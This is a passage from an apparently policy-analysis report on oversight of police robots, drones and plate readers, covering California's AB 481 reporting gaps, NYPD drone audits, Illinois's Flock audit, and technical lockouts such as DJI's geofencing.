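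The law doesn't define "use", and departments have exploited this. ACLU of Northern California and American Friends Service Committee's *AB 481 Requirements and Implementation Regarding Military Equipment* (2025), a memo to local governments, objects that some departments count a rifle or launcher as used only when an officer fires it. Los Angeles police don't count "deployment", which they define as public display of the equipment, as use. San Diego police count displaying a gun and pointing it at someone as separate categories. Under the narrow definition, a department could threaten people with a Taser-armed robot every day and record no uses.

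### Missing reports across California

The American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organisation that campaigns to demilitarise the police, looked for the required documents on the websites of all 58 county sheriffs and the 50 largest city police departments in February and March 2026. Only seven sheriffs and 16 police departments had posted both a policy and every annual report since 2022, according to Lindsay-Poland and Tu (2026), in *Review of AB 481 noncompliance and inaccessibility issues*. That is 23 agencies out of 108, or about one in five. (A footnote names nine sheriffs, but the review elsewhere lists two of them, Kern and Monterey, as having no report for 2022.)

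At least six sheriffs and six city departments had posted no report on the use of their equipment. Eight sheriffs and two city departments had no visible policy. Some "annual reports", including Oceanside's, were only inventories. As a state agency, the California Highway Patrol has to publish a policy but not an annual report. It had posted no policy on its AB 481 page, which was in a section about COVID-19.

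Lindsay-Poland and Tu checked websites rather than conduct, so their figures cannot show how many departments broke their own policies. A department can also post a full set of documents without complying in substance. Los Angeles, Santa Ana and Carlsbad are all among the 16 city departments with full sets, although the same review describes Carlsbad's report as a mere inventory. The check can also make a department look worse than it is. Anaheim is listed as having no visible policy, but city auditors in Sacramento had quoted from its policy a year earlier, so the document exists and was probably hard to find. Lindsay-Poland and Tu sent the review to the state's attorney general and asked for steps to make agencies comply.

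### Los Angeles and Sacramento

Audits inside police departments found problems that checks of their websites could not reveal. The Los Angeles City Controller's *Audit* concluded that the city's police did not fully comply with AB 481. The police did not effectively track items such as grenades and tear gas, or detail when, why and how they had used their equipment. The controller recommended an accurate inventory and fuller disclosure.

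The council had earlier shown little interest in such questions. In February 2024 a committee of the Los Angeles City Council (2024) recommended that the council "note and file" the annual report, which the police's own Audit Division had compiled, because it was "for information only". Under AB 481, the council is supposed to use that report to decide whether the police may keep using each type of equipment.

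Sacramento's police department asked for an audit after finding mistakes in its own equipment counts. The Sacramento Office of the City Auditor's *Audit of Sacramento Police Department's Military Equipment Use Policy and Inventory Practices* (2025) found that the department complied with AB 481 and reported more than most of its peers, but that its inventory was scattered and hard to total. The auditors recommended a single policy making named people responsible for tracking each item from purchase to disposal.

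The auditors' finding of compliance shows that Sacramento had the right documents, but not that officers had followed them. The auditors interviewed staff, watched an inventory count and tried to match 46 types of equipment, chosen by judgement rather than at random, to invoices. The methods they describe do not include checking individual drone flights against the policy.

The auditors also compared ten California departments. Anaheim reported using drones 734 times in a year without giving the purpose of any flight, and Bakersfield gave the purpose of its bomb-squad robot but not how often it was deployed. San Diego reported both numbers and purposes, often with a short account of what happened. AB 481 sets no penalty for a late, incomplete or missing report, and none of the ten departments had lost permission to use its equipment or had to defend its reporting in court.

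The law did narrow one use in Sacramento, though this happened while the city was approving the policy, three years before the audit. Early drafts let police use a long-range acoustic device, a powerful loudspeaker, to sound a warning tone when dispersing a crowd. A speaker from the AFSC told a council committee that police elsewhere had caused people lasting pain with these devices. The committee sent the policy back, and the August 2022 version let police use the device only as a public-address system.

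### Fresno and Santa Ana

Fresno's police did not hold their own community meeting until 25 March 2026, four years after the law took effect. Fresnoland (2026), a local newsroom, reported that the department's annual reports for 2022 to 2025 also did not explain how officers had used the equipment. The 2025 report counts 16 uses of a projectile launcher and lists the purposes the policy allows, but does not describe what happened in any of the 16 cases.

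The city attorney argued in 2025 that the ordinary public-comment period at a council meeting satisfied the law. Lindsay-Poland replied that the public cannot hold a discussion there or expect answers. The police said residents' complaints had not prompted the 2026 meeting. The council president praised the meeting as going "above and beyond" the law, although the law requires it. The council was due to vote on the report the next day, which left almost no time to act on anything residents said.

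In July 2025 a Santa Ana police commander, Mat Sorenson, admitted at a meeting that the department had broken the law for two years, according to LAist's *Santa Ana police have been violating state military equipment law*. The police chief said staff had prepared the 2023 and 2024 reports but, through an "administrative oversight", had neither published them nor taken them to the council. The department's new report did not explain why or how officers had deployed any of its military equipment, which includes one tactical robot. Sorenson blamed state legislators for not specifying how much detail they wanted.

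The department kept using its equipment during those two years. According to police figures in New University's *Santa Ana Police Department addresses inefficiently reporting military equipment usage* (2025), officers deployed it on 30 of 128,856 calls in the year to April 2025. The police presented this share, 0.023 per cent, as a sign of restraint, but it doesn't show whether those 30 deployments followed the policy. Alongside the late reports, the department asked the council to approve a drone programme and $250,000 to buy the drones.

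Public embarrassment at least led Santa Ana to produce the documents, and by early 2026 the AFSC could count it among the departments with a complete set.

### New York's drones and robots

New York City requires its police to publish policies for surveillance technology, but no elected body votes on them. Under the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020, the New York City Police Department (NYPD) must publish a policy at least 90 days before it uses a new surveillance technology and take public comments. If the department enhances an existing technology or uses it for a new purpose, it must publish an addendum. An inspector general in the city's Department of Investigation must audit the policies every year.

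In November 2022 the New York City Department of Investigation reported that the NYPD had grouped related technologies under shared policies, which hid the differences between them and made meaningful oversight harder. City & State (2024) reported that the NYPD defended this by calling its new tools, including a remotely operated robot dog called Digidog, "enhancements" of technologies that its policies already covered. In a second review, in May 2024, the inspector general again said that Digidog needed its own policy, but accepted an addendum to an existing policy for the Knightscope K5, an autonomous patrol robot. The Department of Investigation later recorded that the NYPD had accepted five of the review's seven recommendations and rejected the other two.

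The third review, in December 2024, covered drones. The NYPD had started with 14 in 2018 and had 98 by the time of the review. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2024) reports several kinds of creep.

The policy described remotely operated drones, but some of the department's drones could patrol a set route, recharge and take off again without a pilot, and others had cameras that could lock on to a person or vehicle and follow it. The inspector general found no evidence that officers were using these features yet. The policy also did not mention night vision, two-way audio or attachments for breaking windows. It required one technical unit to operate and supervise every flight, but several other units were flying their own drones. The Transit Bureau, for example, had been flying drones without that unit since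 January 2024, mainly to spot teenagers riding on the roofs of subway trains.

The inspector general decided that the policy didn't need to mention a device that lets a drone carry and drop objects, because the device does not gather information. The police planned to use it to drop floats to swimmers, but it might also drop tear-gas canisters. An auditor applying a surveillance law has no reason to ask about that use.

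The NYPD's own flight counts, which the inspector general compiled, show how quickly the tasks had widened.

| Recorded purpose of the flight | 2022 | 2023 | January to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering emergency calls as a first responder | – | – | 1,715 |
| "Public safety, emergency, or other situation", with a chief's approval | 5 | 387 | 817 |
| Training and testing | 102 | 111 | 125 |
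| Hostages and barricaded suspects | 10 | 21 | 36 |
| Search and rescue | 1 | 12 | 50 |
| Crowds and traffic at large events | 6 | 9 | 16 |

The catch-all category grew from five flights to 387 in a year and made up about 70 per cent of all flights in 2023. All of those flights may have followed the policy, which allowed "other" situations if a chief approved them. The category is too broad for the count to show what the drones were doing.

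On 21 May 2024, the inspector general's office asked the NYPD for drone deployment records for every unit. It received some on 13 December, five days before it published its report, and they covered only the Transit Bureau. The office therefore reported that it could not assess whether the NYPD's drone operations complied with the policy.

In March 2025 the NYPD (2025) accepted all ten recommendations. All were for changes to the policy's wording, and none called for the police to stop doing anything. The office's power to follow up has since looked weak. It published two reports in 2025, neither a general audit under the POST Act, and an acting inspector general still led it when its annual report appeared in April 2026. Sussman (2026), in *Mayor Mamdani Is Not Doing Enough on NYPD Oversight*, reported that the department said it was waiting for a new commissioner to make the appointment.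 The annual report, the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026), counts 275 recommendations to the police on all subjects since 2015, of which the police had fully implemented 58 per cent and rejected 17 per cent.

### How Illinois cut off access

An official audit of plate-reader searches in Illinois did stop a use. A 2023 state law bars agencies from sharing plate data for immigration enforcement or investigations of out-of-state abortions. After journalists reported the Texas sheriff's search for a woman who had had an abortion, Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias, whose office handles plate-reader policy, examined the records of Mount Prospect, a Chicago suburb. His staff found 262 immigration-related searches between mid-January and the end of April 2025, according to Capitol News Illinois.

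In June Giannoulias told Flock to block 46 out-of-state agencies from the system and asked the state's attorney general to look into possible criminal charges, Shaw Local (2025) reported. His office then audited a sample of 12 local agencies and found that US Customs and Border Protection had been accessing Illinois data through a pilot programme that, the office said, Flock's leaders had not known about. Wednesday Journal's *State says Flock Safety broke the law* (2025) reported that the company then paused its federal pilots nationwide. In September the audit led to another order, to the suburb of Forest Park, and the border agency lost its access there too, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Illinois audit finds Forest Park police shared license plate reader data* (2025).

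A sample of 12 was enough because the fault was in a system that all the agencies shared. Drone flights are harder to audit with so small a sample, since each flight may break the policy separately.

The findings have limits. Capitol Fax's *Giannoulias audit shows Illinois license plate data shared with US Customs* (2025) notes that Giannoulias did not say the border agency had been looking for immigration information. Flock's chief legal officer attributed the problem to a communication error, according to ABC7 Chicago's *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*. The Illinois Times reported that police in Springfield, the state capital, did not expect to change how they used their cameras. Blocking outside accounts also left open the "side door" of access through local officers.

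Still, Illinois had advantages that California and New York lacked. The law banned a specific purpose, so an auditor could recognise a breach from the reason an officer had typed. The auditor worked outside the police and had the search records. Flock could also cut off access centrally, so the order could take effect without each police department's cooperation.

### Rewriting the policy to fit the practice

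A department can resolve a breach found in an audit by changing either what it does or what its policy permits. New York mostly changed the policy. NYPD's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021), the original drone policy, begins its description of the drones' work with search and rescue, while NYPD's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) begins with responding to emergency calls. The 2026 policy also discloses the window-breakers, the automatic patrols along beaches and the software that can follow a person during a chase. The Chief of Department or a deputy decides whether an unforeseen use is appropriate.

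The new text describes the drones more accurately than the old one, so residents can now learn from it what the drones can do. It also keeps some limits that an auditor could test, such as bans on using drones for traffic enforcement or to immobilise a suspect. But the audit did not make the police give up any of the undisclosed equipment. An earlier policy change came even sooner after the practice it described. On 31 August 2023 the police announced that they would send drones to complaints about large gatherings, including private parties, over the holiday weekend. On 8 September they issued an addendum updating the list of approved uses.

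AB 481 makes this harder, at least on paper, because a California department needs approval before the new use begins. When the department next seeks approval of its policy, the council must also find that past use complied or that the police have corrected the problem. Yet a council that learns of a breach may "require modifications" to the policy, and that phrase doesn't clearly rule out adding the forbidden use to the permitted ones.

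Such a change is not necessarily an evasion, because a council debate supplies the public argument that Koops wants, even if it comes late. It is different when the police rewrite their own policy and then pass an audit against the new version. To catch that, an auditor needs the old documents to compare current uses with the first stated use as well as the latest policy. AB 481 requires departments to keep every annual report online for as long as they have the equipment, but Lindsay-Poland and Tu found that police in Fresno and Stockton delete the old report when they post a new one.

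It is much harder to tell whether audits also prevent creep, because nobody logs the flights that officers decide against. An officer who expects an auditor to watch the video next month may well reconsider the flight, but long delays weaken that effect. In an unrelated case, Los Angeles police auditors examined stops from 2023, and the public heard the results in September 2026, according to The LA Local's *What LAPD requires during stops and where its gang unit fell short*. In Illinois, by contrast, Giannoulias ordered the out-of-state agencies blocked less than two months after the last search his staff had counted.

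## How technical lockouts work and how they have fared

A technical lockout is supposed to make a forbidden use impossible, whereas an audit can reveal one after it happens. How well a lockout works depends mostly on whom it has to stop.

A simple block or even a warning is often enough to stop a careless operator, who doesn't want to break the rules. A login or a remote shut-off can make a stolen drone nearly worthless, because the thief lacks the passwords and can't ask the maker for help. The lawful owner is much harder to stop. A police department that wants a new use for its robot has the machine, the passwords and plenty of time, and it can ask the maker, which wants to keep its customer, to remove the lock. Because function creep usually comes from lawful owners, a lock that stops only thieves and careless operators does little to prevent it.

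Most drone security protects owners from outsiders. *Security Requirements of Commercial Drones for Public Authorities by Vulnerability Analysis* (2019) proposes minimum requirements for drones that public authorities buy, such as encrypting data and identifying the operator. One requirement also limits insiders, since the drone should not carry out commands beyond an operator's permissions, even if that operator is authorised to fly it. A police chief could use this to keep junior officers from switching on a tracking feature, but it would not restrain the chief, who decides what each officer may do.

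A lock can restrain a whole department only if somebody outside the department controls it. A city could also split control between two bodies, such as the maker and a state regulator, so that neither could remove the lock alone. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes a similar split between two Chinese agencies. According to the paper, a state able to compel both agencies can defeat the safeguard, but doing so leaves a record at each. A similar record would help against function creep by showing that somebody had decided to remove the lock.

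### Locks on payloads and software

The simplest lockout is to leave a capability out of the hardware. A maker can build a robot with no spare mounts, no socket to supply power and data to added equipment, or motors too weak to lift much more than a camera. Nobody can undo these limits with a password. The Predator's weak wings gave this kind of protection by accident, until the Air Force paid engineers to rebuild them. Few police departments could do the same. But a drone that can't carry a weapon may also be unable to carry a loudspeaker or a life jacket.

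A maker can instead keep the mount and have the robot power only approved equipment. When someone attaches a payload, the robot sends it a random number. A chip in the payload uses a secret key to compute a reply, and the robot checks the reply before switching on the power. Some printers use similar checks to reject other companies' ink. The method can block an unapproved spotlight that runs on the robot's battery, but not equipment that works independently of the robot.

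Signed software works in a similar way. The maker signs each update with a private key, and the robot installs only updates whose signature it can verify. With secure boot, the robot repeats the check every time it starts. This stops a department from adding a program the maker hasn't approved, but the maker can still sign a new tracking feature, and makers' own updates are a likely source of software changes. A stricter design could require a second signature from a state agency for anything other than a security fix. This would technically enforce an advance plan for updates like the one the FDA uses for medical devices.

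### Limits on place, and switching off from a distance

Geofencing software compares a drone's GPS position with a stored map and keeps the drone out of forbidden areas. The same software could restrict flights to certain hours, or to within a few hundred metres of an active emergency call. In Chula Vista, a geofence around the amphitheatre could keep police drones away from concerts until the council had voted on that use. But a geofence can't control what a drone is used for in the places it is allowed to fly, because a drone looking for a lost child in a park can have the same GPS position as one filming a rally there.

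Remote disabling lets the maker or another authority send a command that stops the robot from working. A safe version for drones would block the next take-off, because cutting the motors in flight could drop the drone on people below. The main weakness, as with the contract penalties for arming a Spot, is that someone has to discover the breach first.

### Logs and attestation

A tamper-evident log makes a forbidden use harder to hide but doesn't block it. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, a short string of characters computed from that entry's contents. If someone alters or deletes the record of an old flight, the hashes no longer match. An outsider should regularly receive a copy of the latest hash, since otherwise the police could rewrite the whole log. Even then, the log preserves only what the officer entered, which may be a reason as vague as "public safety".

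Remote attestation lets a device prove to someone elsewhere what software it is running. *MADEA* (2025), a design for detecting malicious software on internet-connected devices, describes the usual steps.

1. The verifier, who wants the proof, sends the device a challenge, such as a new random number.
2. A trusted part of the device computes a hash of the installed software, then uses a secret key to sign the hash together with the challenge.
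3. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software. Because the challenge is new each time, an old reply will not pass.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) recommends attestation for drones because it can detect malicious code and altered firmware (the hardware's built-in software). But if the police are the verifier, attestation protects them from hackers without protecting the public from police misuse. To limit function creep, a regulator would have to receive the attestation reports and keep its own list of approved versions. It would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which is not about robots, notes that the strength of the evidence depends partly on the hardware vendor's attestation system.

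Attestation also shows only which software a device has installed, not what the device does with it. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) builds on a stronger method called proof of execution. The verifier names a function, and the device proves that this function ran to completion on a given input and produced a given output. A police drone might use this to prove that face-blurring software had processed a video, but the proof would not rule out that someone had kept an unblurred copy.

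The seven mechanisms differ in which kinds of function creep they can block.

| Mechanism | Payload change | Software change | Task change | Data change | Operator change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spare mounts, power or connections | Mostly | No | No | Only if the robot can't record | No |
| Authenticated payloads | Yes, if the payload depends on the robot | No | No | No | No |
| Signed software | No | Yes, unless the maker signs the change | No | No | No |
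| Geofencing and time limits | No | No | Partly | No | Partly, if the borrower is outside the area |
| Remote disabling | After discovery | After discovery | After discovery | Not for data already copied | After discovery |
| Tamper-evident logs | Reveal only | Reveal only | Reveal only | Reveal only | Reveal only |
| Remote attestation | No | Reveals; blocks if flying requires a valid report | No | No | No |

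Most of the research behind this table concerns security against attackers. *MADEA* includes a proof of concept for consumer devices, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* covers attestation methods for swarms of devices. No published trial seems to have tested attestation or payload authentication as a limit on what a police force does with its own robots. Only geofencing has a long record outside the laboratory, because DJI used it on a very large number of drones for more than a decade.

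### How DJI's geofence worked

DJI introduced no-fly zones in 2013, when consumer drones were new and had few rules. DJI says it wanted to stop people from accidentally flying near places such as airports, prisons and government buildings. In January 2015, a DJI drone crashed in the White House compound. DJI responded with an update it called mandatory, which would block flights within 15.5 miles of central Washington and around more than 10,000 airports. But Kedmey (2015) reported that most owners would not be forced to install it.

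Later that year, after drones had come close to aircraft at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport, Senator Chuck Schumer proposed requiring geofencing in every drone sold in America. The bill stalled (Fortune, 2015), so geofencing remained DJI's own choice. In November the company announced a more flexible system. By default, a drone would not take off in or enter a restricted area, but users with verified accounts could unlock some areas themselves. The most sensitive areas required manual approval from DJI, according to DroneDeploy's *No Fly Zones / Restricted Areas*.

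DJI was never consistent about whether this system was a lock. When it launched, DroneLife (2016) reported that flight was "prevented" in restricted zones, but that DJI called the system "advisory only". In 2025 DJI wrote that it had always been an educational tool, not an enforcement tool, though the distinction would have meant little to a hobbyist whose drone would not take off.

Police could get the lock removed altogether. *QEP*, a guide on DJI's website (Singh, 2021), says the company's Qualified Entities Program gave public safety agencies in North America and Europe certificates that unlocked their drones for at least five years. Applicants had to submit documents such as a pilot's certificate and a list of their drones. Approval took about one to three days in North America, and DJI asked agencies to review their documents twice a year. The Swedish police, who had trained more than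 200 drone officers, said they could now operate "without restrictions".

In November 2021 the police in Everett, Washington, joined the programme under an agreement in which DJI (2021) promised to remove all its geofencing limits within the United States, as well as altitude limits. Colorado's state government published a template letter, *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, for agencies to use in asking DJI to unlock "any and all" of their drones across the state.

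These agencies had good reasons to ask, since they can't wait for approval when there is a fire near an airport. But the certificates covered years of flights rather than a single rescue. Agencies no longer had to make a request before each mission, so no outsider had a chance to ask what the mission was. The geofence still restricted hobbyists but not these agencies, which are the owners most relevant to function creep.

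### Why the blocks became warnings

DJI began replacing its flight blocks with warnings in January 2024, in the United Kingdom and several EU countries including France and Germany. The change reached the United States on 13 January 2025. Former no-fly zones became "enhanced warning zones", where the app displays an alert but doesn't stop the flight, and the map switched to official FAA data. In November 2025 DJI extended the change to its remaining markets and said it would close its unlocking service in early 2026 (DJI, 2025).

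The company gave several reasons. Regulators hold pilots responsible for where they fly, and in more than ten years none had made geofencing compulsory. Instead, they had adopted tools such as Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast the equivalent of a licence plate. DJI's map of airport zones followed an international standard that didn't always match American rules, so the software sometimes blocked flights that the FAA had approved. DroneDJ's *DJI’s global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025) reports that even emergency responders with official clearance had waited hours or days for an unlock code.

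The delays are a strong argument against letting a manufacturer's lock override a regulator's permission, but a weaker one for removing the lock for everyone. Agencies could already get long-term certificates, and DJI could have corrected the map and kept the blocks.

Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, also argued that geofencing "was never going to stop a bad actor from doing something wrong" (quoted in DroneXL, 2025). That is true, and people have defeated geofences and other technical protections on drones. But DJI built the system mainly for people who strayed into restricted airspace by accident, so its failure against determined offenders was no reason to remove it. According to Videomaker's *DJI explains why it dropped no-fly zones*, Welsh pointed out that French and American manufacturers had no such zones. A voluntary lock puts its maker at a disadvantage if customers can buy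 a competitor's drone without one.

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former policy head, was among the critics who worried about safety, and he noted that the change came almost exactly ten years after the White House crash. C-UAS Hub, which reported his remarks, also points out that drones weighing less than 0.55 pounds are exempt from Remote ID, so they may lack the replacement DJI cited.

Days before DJI removed its flight blocks in the United States, a DJI Mini hit a plane that was fighting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, where the FAA had restricted flights. Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* quotes an explanation that a drone had to be online before the flight to receive newly created zones. The crash therefore shows a weakness of geofencing in emergencies, when the map has to change within hours. The pilot was traced, but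 only after the plane was damaged. DJI gave the FBI the owner's email address and shipping details, according to PetaPixel's *DJI Says Getting Rid of No-Fly Zones Will Aid Emergency Services* (2025). The pilot received 14 days in prison, 30 days of home detention and a $156,000 fine, DroneDJ reports.

One crash can't show how well geofencing worked overall, because the news doesn't cover flights that were blocked. DJI said in January 2025 that a year of warnings in Europe had produced "no evidence of increased risk", but published no figures with that statement. In 2021 it had credited geofencing and its other voluntary features, on its website, with an "outsized impact on the safety record of drones". Both statements could be true if pilots had since become better informed, though DJI had an interest in making each one when it did.

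DJI could add the lock, lift it for favoured customers and then withdraw it without a public decision. A city could make a lock harder to withdraw by requiring it in a permit or purchase contract. American regulators have so far preferred legal limits. In 2026 the FAA proposed restricting drone flights over critical sites, usually up to 400 feet and only within the property line. sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026) calls such a restriction a "virtual no trespassing sign", which is fair because it prohibits a flight but doesn't physically prevent it.

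### Software that pauses for a human

Geofencing does not restrict how data is used after a drone lands. In the *Artificial Intelligence Collection*, the legal researchers Emanuilov, Fantin, Marquenie and Vogiatzoglou propose designing police software to limit the purposes for which data can be used. Their proposal concerns predictive policing, which uses data to estimate where crimes will happen or who might commit them. Before deployment, developers and police would agree what data the software needs and for which types of crime, and the software would enforce those limits. If a request raised doubts about whether a new use was compatible with the original one, the system "could be taught to pause any action" until people had assessed it. A later change of purpose would require a new assessment.

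In a drone programme, the software might let a detective search video from a burglary call for evidence of that burglary. A request to search the same video for people who attended a march would go to a reviewer. This would address data change as it happens, which an annual audit can't do. It would also stop a department from treating "law enforcement" as a single purpose that covers every search.

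The proposal is untested, and its hardest step is recognising a new purpose. The software can check the camera, the date and the officer's account, but it mostly has to rely on the officer for the reason. Officers often enter something like "investigation", as Flock's search logs show. A reviewer inside the department might also approve requests as a formality.

Kornweitz objects that pausing a system can harm people who depend on it, such as those who can't receive documents until it processes their data. A pause therefore needs an emergency override. Kornweitz also doubts control by design more generally, which is a good reason not to rely on software alone. But a pause can still be useful, because making a detective ask an outside reviewer creates a decision that someone can contest.

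The researchers Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would also attach purpose limits to training data and trained AI models. Their proposal, described in a University of Oxford talk announcement, is for regulation rather than a working lock, and addresses the reuse of models that current data protection law doesn't cover. But Nguyen and colleagues found that software trained without pictures of people could still pick out individuals, so restricting the training data may not restrict what a model can do. A lock would also have to control which searches officers can run.

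Central control over access has a better record than any of these proposals. Flock blocked out-of-state agencies in Illinois, which stopped a forbidden use but left open the "side door" of access through local officers.

### What a lock costs

Any lock that blocks forbidden flights can also block a rescue, for example when the search for a missing child crosses a flight boundary or a firefighter needs an unapproved gas sensor. An override solves this, but officers may come to use it routinely, as New York's police did with their catch-all category for drone flights. An override should therefore expire after each incident and automatically notify someone outside the department.

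Locks also make repairs harder. DJI tied its unlocking certificates to the serial number of each drone's flight controller, so an agency that had a drone repaired usually had to send in new paperwork before the certificate would work again. Payload authentication could create a bigger problem by letting a maker reject other companies' cameras and batteries and cite safety to justify a monopoly on spare parts.

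The maker also gains power over public agencies. To join DJI's programme, Everett's police had to agree to settle most disputes through binding arbitration instead of in court. A department has little bargaining power when one company dominates the market. WBUR's *Are Chinese commercial drones a threat to national security?* (2025) put DJI's share of the American commercial market at more than 75 per cent, and American lawmakers regard the Chinese company's position as a security threat.

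Remote control makes that concern more serious. If a maker can ground every drone after a breach, a hostile government that controls the maker, or a hacker who breaks into its systems, might be able to ground them during a disaster. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) lists wireless updates and the attestation system itself among the things drone operators must protect. A city could reduce the risk by requiring two organisations to approve a shut-off and by letting drones finish flights already under way, but both precautions would delay a shut-off after a real breach.

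### Why an electronic lock would not have stopped the Dallas bomb

The bomb in Dallas weighed far less than the robot's arm was built to lift. A weight limit low enough to block the bomb would also have prevented the robot from picking up most suspicious parcels. Payload authentication would not have helped either, because the arm can grip an object without any electrical connection through which the robot could check it.

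Software locks would have been just as ineffective. The operator used the arm and wheels in the normal way, so signed software would have run as usual and an attestation report would have shown nothing wrong. To stop the robot, a geofence would have had to exclude a college building where police could legitimately send a robot to look for a bomb. A remote shut-off could have worked only if someone outside the department had learned of the plan in time.

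If a maker added a camera system that recognises explosives, the software would still have to tell whether the robot was carrying a bomb towards people or away from them, because handling explosives is part of a bomb-disposal robot's job. In Dallas the target was behind a wall, where the robot's camera might not have seen him. An operator would also need a way to override the software's mistakes, since a robot that froze while holding a live bomb could kill someone.

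The only reliable physical lockout is a robot that can't carry things. A department could send a small robot with a camera and a loudspeaker but no arm to look inside a building or talk to a hostage-taker, and keep the larger robot with the bomb squad. A chief could still order the larger robot to the scene, so the department would also need a rule about who may release it and for what.
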